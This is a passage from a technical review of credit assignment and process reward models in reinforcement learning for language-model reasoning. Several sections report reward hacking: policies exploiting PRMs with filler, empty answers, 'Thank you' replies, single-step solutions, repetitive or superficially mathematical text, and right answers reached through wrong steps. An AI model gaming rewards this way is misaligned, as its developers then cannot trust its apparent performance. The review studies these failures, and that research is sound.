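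Recent work on better critics includes *TPPO* (2026), in which the critic produces one number per token. The running total of these numbers gives the log-odds of success. For D, the total would start at 0, rise to about 1.4 by token 200 and fall to −2.2 after the mistake.

### Sampling continuations instead

A training system can also estimate the value of a prefix without a critic, by having the model continue from it several times and counting how many continuations succeed. With text, this only requires feeding the prefix back into the model, whereas in most robotics tasks it is impractical because the system can't return to an arbitrary earlier moment.

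VinePPO, the method of Kazemnejad and colleagues, samples $K$ continuations at the start of each reasoning step and averages their rewards:

$$\hat V(h) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R_j, \qquad \hat A_k = \hat V(h_{k+1}) - \hat V(h_k)$$

Every token in a step gets that step's advantage, and the rest of PPO stays the same. The extra continuations serve only to estimate values, so the model doesn't train on them.

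Zhang's survey gives a different formula for VinePPO, $R - \hat V(h_k)$, the trace's final reward minus the value before the step. Both formulas are correct on average, but for D's three segments the survey's gives −0.5, −0.8 and −0.1, while the original gives +0.3, −0.7 and −0.1. The survey's formula penalizes the factorization for a later mistake.

Kazemnejad and colleagues used nine continuations per step by default. With nine, the standard error is about 0.21 for the estimated credit of D's first segment and about 0.17 for that of its mistake. This is precise enough to detect the mistake reliably, but a gain of 0.3 could easily look like zero. A useless step in the middle of an undecided trace would get a random credit of about ±0.24. The noise disappears once the outcome is settled, because all the continuations then have the same outcome.

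To test PPO's critic on the same task, the team closely approximated the true value at each step by sampling 256 continuations. With a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the critic's predictions came within 0.05 of the true value at most 65% of the time, compared with 70–90% for VinePPO. For most of training, the critic was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Its errors grew towards the end of a trace, where the text is less like its training data, while VinePPO's errors shrank.

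This critic's predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variance in outcomes, so it seemed well trained by the usual measure. But a critic can score well on that measure by telling easy questions from hard ones, while credit depends on differences within a single trace.

Sampling the continuations made each training iteration up to twice as slow as PPO's for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as slow for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy 1.5 times as fast overall for the larger model and 3 times as fast for the smaller, because it needed far fewer updates. It also saved the 112 gigabytes of memory that a critic took for the larger model. At any given accuracy on the training questions, VinePPO was more accurate on new ones than the other methods were, which suggests that it learned less from chance features of particular traces.

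### Segments and trees

Most steps change little, so valuing every step wastes samples. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses fewer boundaries. It treats any token to which the model gave a low probability as a cutpoint, a place where the trace could have gone another way, and divides the trace into segments with equal numbers of cutpoints. A boundary can fall in the middle of a step in the argument. For short traces, a version called SPO-chain samples nine continuations at each boundary and applies each segment's credit only to its cutpoints.

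On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a 1.1-billion-parameter model did slightly better with segments of two cutpoints than with segments of five, and much worse with segments of 100. Dividing the trace therefore gave most of the benefit, and finer division added little. The next table shows accuracy in per cent and separates the effect of segment credit from the effect of updating only the improbable tokens.

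| Credit | Update all tokens | Update improbable tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| One advantage per trace (GRPO) | 45.7 | 53.6 |
| One advantage per segment (SPO-chain) | 55.0 | 56.7 |

Segment credit adds 9.3 points when training updates all tokens, but only 3.1 when training skips the probable ones. The benefits overlap because both methods reduce updates to tokens that could hardly have affected the result. On this benchmark, skipping probable tokens provided most of the gain, and it needs no extra sampling.

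For longer traces, Guo and colleagues use a variant called SPO-tree, which arranges the samples in a tree so that every branch can serve as training data. The model writes six openings for a question, six continuations of each opening and six endings for each continuation, for a total of 216 traces. Each trace has only three segments, and the last one runs to the end of the trace. The value of a branch is the average reward of the endings below it, and its advantage is that value minus the average for its siblings.

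They compared this method with GRPO on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that already wrote long traces. During training, traces were limited to about 2,000 tokens at first and 4,000 later. The table shows percentage accuracy on 500 competition problems under three length limits.

| Token limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
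| 4,000 | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32,000 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

The lead over GRPO falls from almost 12 points to less than one as the limit rises. The model seems to have learned to solve much the same problems in fewer tokens, which fits Guo and colleagues' suggestion that more precise credit taught it to reach its answers more directly. Under a tight limit, a detour lowers the chance of finishing in time, so it gets negative credit instead of zero.

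### Going back to an earlier thought

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the extra samples on one point per question. The prompt makes the model write its trace as a series of separate thoughts. The system samples four ordinary traces, then returns to an earlier thought in a failed one and samples four new continuations from there. Each continuation gets an advantage relative to the other three, as in GRPO, and the model trains only on the new text. One version chooses the return point at random. In the other, Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), the model rereads the failed trace and identifies its first wrong thought.

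The choice matters because a group of continuations provides no training signal when all its members get the same reward. Just before D's mistake, where the prefix value is 0.8, four continuations would include both right and wrong answers 59% of the time. Just after it, where the value is 0.1, this falls to 34%, and it keeps falling as D approaches its wrong answer. The team also shows theoretically that, for a single update, if only a fraction $p$ of the points in a trace leave room for improvement, a method that could identify them perfectly would need only $p^2$ times as many samples.

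In the experiments, random resets did about as well as GRPO with the same number of samples. SRPO had the best score on seven of ten benchmarks with a 14-billion-parameter model and on six of ten with a 7-billion-parameter one. Training used olympiad problems, so if resets had improved mathematical reasoning, the gain should have appeared first on new problems of that kind. But the larger model scored 26.0% on those before training, 25.0% after GRPO and 25.5% after SRPO. Its score on physics questions rose from 26.6% to 45.5%, with a standard deviation of about 12 points between runs.

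The results on programming are clearer. SRPO reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times faster, though the test used the training problems with different checks on the code. Samanta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 mark where each failed attempt first went wrong. About half of SRPO's resets were at or before that point. At least one of the four continuations succeeded after 28.7% of these resets, compared with 16.3% of the resets that came later and kept the error.

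### Credit that ignores the order of steps

Prefix-value credit depends on the order of the text. Suppose a trace contains two checks. Either one alone would raise the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, and both together would also raise it to 0.8. Whichever check comes first gets +0.3 credit, and the other gets none.

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, divide such gains among the segments. A segment's credit is its average contribution over every order in which the segments could have been added, so each check gets +0.15. The credits still sum to the total, and a segment that never matters gets zero. Zhang describes SCAR, a method that applies Shapley values to language models. Exact values require the reward for every subset of the segments, or about a million subsets for 20 segments, so SCAR estimates the values from a sample. It also isn't obvious what value to give a subset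 the model might never write, such as a proof with its second step missing.

### What an estimate of credit measures

A prefix value always belongs to a particular policy. If the model later learns to catch its own slips, the value after D's mistake might rise from 0.1 to 0.6, and the credit for the same ten tokens would change from −0.7 to −0.2. Nor does credit measure correctness. A valid step towards algebra that the model can't do lowers the prefix value, and an invalid step that leads it to the right number raises it. (Step labels that developers make from sampled continuations have the same weakness.)

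This limits how much finer credit can improve the honesty of a trace. In the earlier example of the number copied from a stray line of the answer key, uniform credit reinforces the garbled arithmetic along with everything else. If the model would have copied the number anyway, prefix-value credit gives the arithmetic zero credit, which is an improvement. But it still rewards whatever commits the model to copying, and it does not penalize the model for leaving the answer key out of the trace.

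A critic's estimate is a prediction, so it may also reflect only correlation. Suppose a critic fails to detect D's mistake and the model then writes "Wait". Models often write this word when an attempt is going badly, so the critic might lower its prediction at that token and assign "Wait" negative credit, even though the word improves the chance of recovery. Sampling continuations with and without the word would show its real effect.

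The same caution applies to signals that take less compute. In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park (2026) measure how much more probable each token becomes when the prompt already contains the right answer. They found that adjusting advantages by this signal could destabilize training unless they capped the adjustment and kept it from reversing the sign of the trace's advantage. With these limits, average accuracy on seven mathematics and science benchmarks was 34.0%, compared with 31.5% when all tokens of a trace shared one advantage. But including the answer in the prompt would also make an unsupported early mention of "24" more probable, so a high score doesn't show that a token helped.

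Sampled continuations come closest to an experiment, provided the system returns to the same state. Zhang points out that feeding text back into a model isn't the same as resuming the original computation, which also includes stored intermediate results and the state of the random sampler. He cites work by Matteson (2026) showing that this difference adds noise to estimates of token credit. Researchers can measure the noise by repeating the same branch several times.

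Hidden information outside the model causes a more serious problem, as Zhang proves with a small example. Suppose a hidden coin flip determines which of two actions an agent takes, and the reward is always 1. The records don't include what the other action would have earned for the same flip. Either action could be better than the other by half a point on average, and the records would be identical in both cases. More data of the same kind therefore wouldn't determine even whether an action's credit should be positive or negative.

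Tool-using agents often face this problem. A web page may have changed since the agent first read it, and going back to the 40th turn of a programming task means restoring every file as it was. Some methods for agents therefore reweight tokens instead of estimating values. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% to 15% of what small models wrote in puzzles and a simulated shop controlled the environment, and the rest was reasoning. Its method, ActFocus, reduces the weight of reasoning tokens and raises that of uncertain action tokens. It improved final success rates by an average of 17 points over PPO and 35 over GRPO. The paper argues that the useful signal lies in the actions, because the model's uncertainty about its actions correlated with how much rewards varied between attempts, while its uncertainty in the reasoning did not. The reasoning may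 still matter, since it may determine which action the model takes, but ActFocus trains it less directly than uniform credit would.

### Does finer credit win at scale?

The clearest gains come from small models and short traces. Longer traces require more computation for sampling because there are more points to value and each continuation is longer. Zhang estimates that competition problems take 20 to 100 steps. For a 23,000-token trace with 50 steps, sampling nine continuations per step would take about 5 million tokens, enough for 225 traces of that length. A developer could use the same computation to sample more traces with uniform credit, which also averages out noise. Guo and colleagues left VinePPO out of their tests on long traces for this reason.

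Kazemnejad and colleagues nevertheless argue for careful updates. They say that a program that starts by acting at random gains most from collecting more experience, whereas a capable language model needs precise updates. Difficult questions with checkable answers are also scarce, so it is useful to learn more from each one.

Developers of large models have mostly not followed this advice. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), Alibaba's report on a 30-billion-parameter model for very long documents, gives every token of a trace the same advantage. When the model works through a document in pieces and updates a written memory after each, all the updates share the advantage of the final answer. According to the report, a value network would need too much computation on such long inputs. Training for Magistral, Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 also compares whole traces within a group. These choices show that uniform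 credit is good enough to train strong models. They are weak evidence about which method would teach a model more from a given trace, because saving computation was at least one reason for them.

There are few direct comparisons, and their results conflict. VAPO is the best evidence that finer credit helps with a larger model and long traces. It matched DAPO's score with 60% as many update steps, though that figure excludes the compute needed to train and run the critic. But when Samanta and colleagues tested SPO-tree on their 14-billion-parameter model, after training on only 400 problems, it performed roughly the same as GRPO on most benchmarks. *TPPO* describes another 2026 method, SPPO, which abandons token-level values in PPO because they were unstable and returns to treating the whole trace as one action.

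## Process supervision: rewarding individual steps

Prefix-value credit can reward a false step that happens to lead to the right answer. Process supervision tries to reward sound steps directly. A person or a model judges each step of a trace, and the developer favours traces whose steps pass. The usual tool is a process reward model (PRM), a language model trained to score each step.

### Three sources of step labels

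To train a PRM, a developer needs traces with labeled steps. The first labels came from people. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it was false or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right answer. All steps before the mistake were labeled "correct", and the mistake and all later steps were labeled "incorrect". In trace D, an annotator would mark the start of the wrong multiplication, at token 201.

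Human labels are expensive, so many developers use sampled continuations instead. They let a model finish the solution $k$ times from the end of step $t$ and check the answers. *SCAN* (2025) gives the usual rule:

$$c_t = \frac{\text{number of continuations that reach the right answer}}{k}, \qquad y_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c_t > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The score $c_t$ estimates the prefix value, and the label $y_t$ crudely converts it into a yes or no. After D's mistake, the chance of still reaching 24 was 0.1. With eight continuations, the mistake would get the label "correct" 57% of the time, because only one has to succeed. The opposite error is common on hard problems. If the model succeeds once in 20 attempts even after a flawless start, a correct step gets the label "incorrect" 66% of the time.

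The third source is a judge, usually a large general-purpose language model, which reads the solution and checks each step. Its verdict doesn't depend on whether another model could finish the problem. But the judge can accept a false step that looks plausible, or reject a valid one that it can't follow.

### Selecting answers and training the policy

Developers usually build a PRM from a model that is already good at mathematics. They replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, then train the model to predict each step's label at the end of that step. A generative PRM, described in *PRO-Step* (2026), writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict.

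Developers use PRM scores for selection and for training. In selection, also called best-of-N, the policy generates several solutions and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In training, the scores serve as rewards for updating the policy.

A PRM that is good at selecting solutions can still be a bad training reward. Selection only requires it to rank solutions that the policy would have written anyway. Training is a much harder test because the policy shifts towards whatever the PRM scores highly, including text unlike anything in the PRM's training data.

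### Right answers with wrong steps

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first broad comparison of process and outcome feedback, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Besides wrong answers, they measured trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step.

Their outcome-based method was Self-Taught Reasoner, which trains a model on its own solutions that reach the right answer. The process-based method was imitation of human-written solutions, which supervises every step but doesn't grade any. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the team also tried two kinds of reward model for selecting among them, a PRM and an outcome reward model, which was trained only to predict whether the final answer would be right. The table gives error rates in per cent.

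| Training | Selection | Wrong answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |

The two kinds of training gave similar answer accuracy, but the outcome-trained model had many more wrong steps behind its right answers. For example, one of its solutions stated that "there are 2 days in a day" but still correctly found that a man uses 12 face masks in two days. The exact error rates are uncertain because raters often disagreed. The outcome-trained model's rate of 19.8% falls to 7.9% if only errors that both raters found count, and rises to 31.7% if one rater is enough. The model trained on human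 solutions has a lower rate by either count, at 4.8% and 18.0%.

The outcome reward model was nearly as good as the PRM at avoiding wrong steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels, which recorded only the final result, just 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for such a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer.

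The team then used the reward models for training. For a model that started from a few-example prompt, replacing the answer check with the outcome reward model's score cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%, with the same selection method in both cases. Training with the PRM helped less. The model trained on human solutions had a trace error of 3.5% when the PRM only selected among its solutions and 3.8% when the PRM was also used in training. Without selection, PRM training reduced wrong answers from 41.1% to 34.4%, about the same as training on right answers alone (35.0%), while training with the outcome reward model reduced them to 31.2%.

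### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

OpenAI then tested process supervision with much more data and harder problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2024, first circulated in 2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one. To make the labels more informative, the team mostly chose solutions that the current PRM rated highly despite a wrong answer. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing at random.

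The PRM scored each solution by multiplying together the probabilities that its steps were correct. Given 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM selected one with the right answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model, unlike the PRM, got slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, evidently because it scored some wrong solutions above correct ones.

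The two reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using labels from the large PRM instead of from humans, and step labels again did better than outcome labels.

These results all concern selection. Lightman and colleagues chose not to use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, and they judged success by the final answer instead of the steps. They nevertheless argue that process supervision is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. They say it has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. Their experiments support the performance claim for selection in mathematics, but they did not test what a policy would learn to write if the PRM's scores became its reward.

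### What noisy labels teach a PRM

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced human labellers with sampled continuations and tested the resulting PRM for both training and selection. Using the PRM to reward individual steps in PPO raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Using the PRM to select among the trained model's answers then raised accuracy to 89.1% and 43.5%. The gains from training are measured against the model before PPO, so they include any improvement that rewarding only the answer would have produced.

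Alibaba's Qwen team followed the same approach on a larger scale, with disappointing results. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared PRMs trained on the three kinds of label. One test was selection among eight solutions, averaged over seven benchmarks. The other was ProcessBench, in which the PRM has to find the first wrong step or recognize that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score is high only if the PRM does well on solutions both with and without errors.

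| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Accuracy, best of 8 (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Continuations, own data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge, own data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, OpenAI's data | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Human labels were clearly best for finding errors, although there were fewer of them and they covered only one set of problems. For selection, the differences were small. None of the four PRMs beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%.

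Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two tests to the policy's tendency to reach right answers through wrong steps. They checked a sample of its solutions with right answers by hand and found that many contained wrong steps, especially on harder problems. A PRM that gives such solutions low scores does worse in selection than one that overlooks their errors. To measure how often PRMs overlook these errors, the team tested them on ProcessBench solutions with a right answer but a faulty step. A PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data detected the fault in 3.8% of them on average, compared with 38.2% for one trained on human labels.

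Some PRMs also seemed to score mainly the answer. Four of the publicly released models the team examined gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Selecting solutions by their lowest step score, or by the product of the step scores, then depends largely on the last step. A developer who chooses a PRM by how well it selects solutions may therefore end up with something close to an outcome reward model.

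To fix this, they kept only the solutions for which the continuations and a judge agreed on where the error was, about 40% of the data. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained this way scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and beat majority voting by 1.4 points when used to select answers. However, OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model that the team simply prompted to find errors, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench.

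Zhang's survey of credit assignment treats PRM scores as proxies for credit unless someone calibrates them against sampled continuations or direct interventions. Credit and correctness are different targets, so a PRM calibrated for one will be somewhat wrong about the other. The survey's view is therefore consistent with the Qwen results, in which labels based on continuations were the worst at finding errors.

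### DeepSeek's case against PRMs

The same month, DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1, which it trained without PRMs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) states that the company used no learned reward model for either outcomes or steps in reasoning tasks, because the policy exploits such models in large-scale training. Retraining the reward model in response would take a lot of computation and complicate the training process.

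DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces the project's development, lists two further reasons why DeepSeek dropped them. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

Steps are harder to define and label in long traces than in the tidy solutions in the earlier studies. Suppose D had written "Wait" at token 250 and gone back to the right rule. If annotators label everything after the first major mistake "incorrect", the recovery gets the same label as the mistake. Training a model with a PRM based on such labels could make it less likely to correct itself. The Qwen results support DeepSeek's point about judging correctness, at least for the labelling methods that were cheap enough to use at scale in early 2025.

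DeepSeek's own example of a policy exploiting a reward model comes from the last stage of R1's training, when models trained on preferences scored answers to general questions. DeepSeek used these scores only in the final 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. These models did not score individual reasoning steps, so the example doesn't show how a policy would exploit a PRM.

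### How filler earns reward

One way to exploit a PRM follows from how reinforcement learning adds up rewards. Suppose a PRM scores the four steps of a trace 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and the third step contains a mistake. In the standard formulation, a step's return is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards.

| Step | Score | Return, sum rule | Return, minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
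| 2 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 (mistake) | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The step scores in the trace sum to 2.9. If the model adds two safe steps at the beginning, such as restating the question and announcing a plan, and each scores 0.9, the total rises to 4.7, even though the mistake remains and the answer is no better. The sum rule also gives the mistake a higher return than the sound step after it, because more steps follow it. If the reward is instead the minimum step score, the trace receives 0.2 with or without the added steps.

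Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, noticed that researchers normally use the minimum or the product when they select solutions with a PRM, but the sum when they train with one. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum in training too. The worst step determines the return of every step up to and including itself, and later steps get zero. (Their PRM gives bad steps negative scores, so zero is neutral.) To implement this without changing the rest of the training code, they reweight the scores:

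$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\; r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of step $i$, and $\tau$, which they set to 0.1, controls how strongly the lowest score dominates. Of the four steps above, the lowest-scoring one gets 99.7% of the weight. The reweighted scores add up to 0.202, or 0.203 with the two filler steps included.

They trained a PRM on OpenAI's human labels and used it to train three small Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the sum rule collapsed at step 25. By step 80, its average score on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. In one training example, the sum rule raised the probability of the steps that planned the solution and lowered the probability of the steps that carried it out, and the model learned to think about problems without solving them.

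With the minimum rule, training was stable for more than 200 steps. The next table shows average accuracy in per cent. For the last column, the PRM scored every trace, and a tenth of the problems also had an answer check.

| Base model | Before training | Answer check only | PRM only | PRM and some answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
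| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training with the PRM alone matched training with the answer check and needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. Combining the two did best, but for Qwen2.5-Math-7B nearly all of the lead comes from one set of 40 contest questions. On the other four benchmarks, the three methods are within a point of each other. The figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they leave out what happened later in training. (The paper reports an average of 49.3 for PRM-only training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the five benchmark scores average 48.3.)

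More reward hacking occurred later. In the PRM-only run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the PRM's scores kept rising after step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and the same thing eventually happened in every PRM-only run. The model learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. A PRM of this kind scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it scores "Thank you" as a harmless step even when no solution follows.

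Cheng and colleagues found another kind of reward hacking when they subtracted a baseline for each step. Traces with more steps then lost more reward, so the model put its entire solution into a single step, which kept the PRM from scoring the reasoning piece by piece.

Checking some answers prevented the empty responses but not every failure. At step 361 of a run with doubled process rewards, the model began writing long, repetitive traces that still ended in the right answer, and accuracy collapsed within five updates. The checker gave these traces full reward, and the PRM's training data contained no such text.

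Lightman and colleagues saw a mild form of the filler problem two years earlier, without any reinforcement learning. In the first phase of their data collection, labellers built up solutions one acceptable step at a time. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made hardly any progress.

### Text that looks like mathematics

A policy can also learn to produce text that resembles good reasoning, which is harder to spot than an empty response. *PAPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B for 1,000 steps using only a judging model's step scores as the reward. Accuracy on OlympiadBench fell to 2.4%. The same base model scored 35.3% before training in Cheng and colleagues' tests.

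In a case study of five problems with three responses each, the collapsed model's responses to the harder problems drifted off topic and none was correct, but they remained well formatted and superficially mathematical, which a judging model tends to reward. They were also two to three times as long as those of a model trained only on answers. On an easier problem, the collapsed model still found the right answer but padded the solution. The study illustrates the collapse but is too small to measure how often each symptom occurs.

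Cheng and colleagues had hoped that generative PRMs would fix some of the failures they saw, because a model that writes out its reasons could notice an empty or repetitive response. The collapse in *PAPO* suggests that a grader's language ability isn't enough to prevent such failures. *VeriGate* (2026) attributes them to systematic errors in the PRM, which come from imperfect labels and from text unlike its training data. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that automatic answer checks removed the need for a learned, exploitable judge of outcomes, but PRMs bring one back for steps. It proposes having a program check each step against a declared format for its inputs and outputs, but ordinary prose doesn't have such a format.

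### PRIME and step rewards without step labels

PRIME, short for Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards, takes another way round the cost of labels. It builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which shows how to get scores for parts of a trace from a reward model trained only on final results. The reward model is itself a language model $\pi_\phi$, and each token's reward depends on how its probability compares with that under a fixed reference model:

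$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant. A token twice as probable under $\pi_\phi$ gets about $+0.69\beta$, and one half as probable gets about $-0.69\beta$. Training makes the sum of these rewards high for traces with right answers and low for the others. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls this family implicit PRMs and includes a method that guesses step labels from the final result.

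PRIME keeps updating the implicit PRM with new results while the policy trains, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains. It adds the PRM's token rewards to the outcome reward and uses a leave-one-out baseline. The updates should make the PRM harder to exploit, because traces that score well but end in wrong answers are used to correct it. However, the updates require a right-or-wrong result for every trace. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME works only on tasks with such results, and instead trains its own implicit PRM on comparisons between pairs of attempts.

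An implicit PRM has no independent information about whether a step is valid. Training constrains only the total reward for the whole trace, and many ways of dividing that total among the tokens would fit the same results. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) criticizes training these models on complete traces and then using them to score incomplete ones. If garbled arithmetic regularly came before a copied right answer, an implicit PRM could learn to reward the garbled arithmetic.

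The available tests fit this concern. Zhang and colleagues evaluated two 7-billion-parameter implicit PRMs from the PRIME project. Both scored about 31 on ProcessBench. When a solution reached the right answer despite a faulty step, the two models found that step in 23.5% and 27.4% of cases. They were also among the models that often gave the last step their lowest score. A policy trained with PRIME did well on final answers, averaging 48.9% on Cheng and colleagues' five benchmarks. But two models trained from the same base with only an answer check scored 48.0% and 48.3%, so the benefit of the token rewards is hard to see in final accuracy.

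### Grading whole proofs

In November 2025, DeepSeek returned to learned graders for mathematical proofs, where checking the final answer doesn't help. Proof problems often have no numerical answer, and models trained on numerical answers often write invalid proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to grade proofs and another to write them. The grader, or verifier, lists the flaws in a proof and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound overall but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

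The verifier first trained on proofs that mathematicians had graded, with a reward that depended on how close its grade was to theirs. It could therefore be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right grade while inventing the flaws that justified it. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed flaws exist and support the grade, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss in the accuracy of its grades. The meta-verifier assigned both quality scores, though, so they may partly reflect its biases.

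The model that wrote the proofs had a similar weakness. When asked to assess its own work, it tended to call a proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. So the team had it write a self-assessment after each proof and rewarded both:

$$R = 0.76\, s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\, m$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's grade, $s'$ is the grade the model gives itself, and $m$ is the quality of the self-assessment. With $m = 1$, the rewards are as follows.

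| Verifier's grade | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

If a proof fails, the model gets a higher reward for reporting the failure than for claiming success. It gets a still higher reward if it repairs the flaw first, which is what Shao and colleagues wanted to encourage. But the formula rewards agreement with the verifier, which isn't always the same as honesty. If the verifier misses a flaw and gives the proof a grade of 1, a model that reports the flaw gets a reward of 0.88 instead of 1.

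The verifier therefore has to improve along with the proofs. For each new proof, the team sampled many analyses and had the meta-verifier check the flaws they reported. A proof got a low grade only if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave it that grade, and full marks only if it confirmed none of the reported flaws. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human graders.

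The best evidence that the proofs are rigorous, and don't merely score well with the verifier, comes from mathematical experts who assessed the model's highest-scoring proofs for recent contests. The paper doesn't say whether these experts were independent of DeepSeek. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. In these tests, the model started with 64 proofs per problem, each analysed 64 times, and refined the best over up to 16 rounds. The scores therefore reflect the search as well as the training, and no experiment isolates the contribution of the meta-verifier or of the self-assessment.

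The team also reports that the model outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems. This is weaker evidence because the proofs were graded by the model's own verifier. A model trained to score well with that verifier has an advantage even if its proofs are no sounder.

Although it judges reasoning, this method doesn't assign credit to steps. Shao and colleagues trained with GRPO, so the whole output still shares one advantage. The verifier also reads only the finished proof, so any exploratory working before it gets the same indirect reinforcement as under an outcome reward. (The consequences of grading that working for incriminating content are a separate matter.)

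*LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier for ordinary mathematical prose using step labels from Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. These labels avoid both the noise of sampled continuations and the mistakes of a judging model. But the verifier is still a learned model, so a policy trained with it as a reward could learn to write prose that it scores too highly.

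## Explicit rewards and penalties for length

A developer can also discourage useless steps without judging them, by making length part of the reward. A program can count tokens exactly, so the length term needs no learned grader that the policy could exploit. However, a token count does not distinguish B's detour from D's check, since each takes about 200 tokens.

### Kimi k1.5's length reward

During reinforcement learning, Moonshot AI's model wrote longer and longer traces. Its accuracy improved, but *Kimi k1.5* (2025) calls the growth "overthinking" and notes that it made training and use expensive. The company added a reward that compares each trace with the shortest and longest ones for the same question:

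$$u_i = 0.5 - \frac{T_i - T_{\min}}{T_{\max} - T_{\min}}$$

A correct trace gets $u_i$, and a wrong one gets the smaller of $u_i$ and zero. Moonshot multiplies this value by a weight, assumed to be 0.2 in the table, and adds the result to the correctness reward.

| Trace | Correctness | Length reward | Total | Total minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.5 | 1.1 | +0.625 |
| B | 1 | −0.5 | 0.9 | +0.425 |
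| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.475 |
| D | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.575 |

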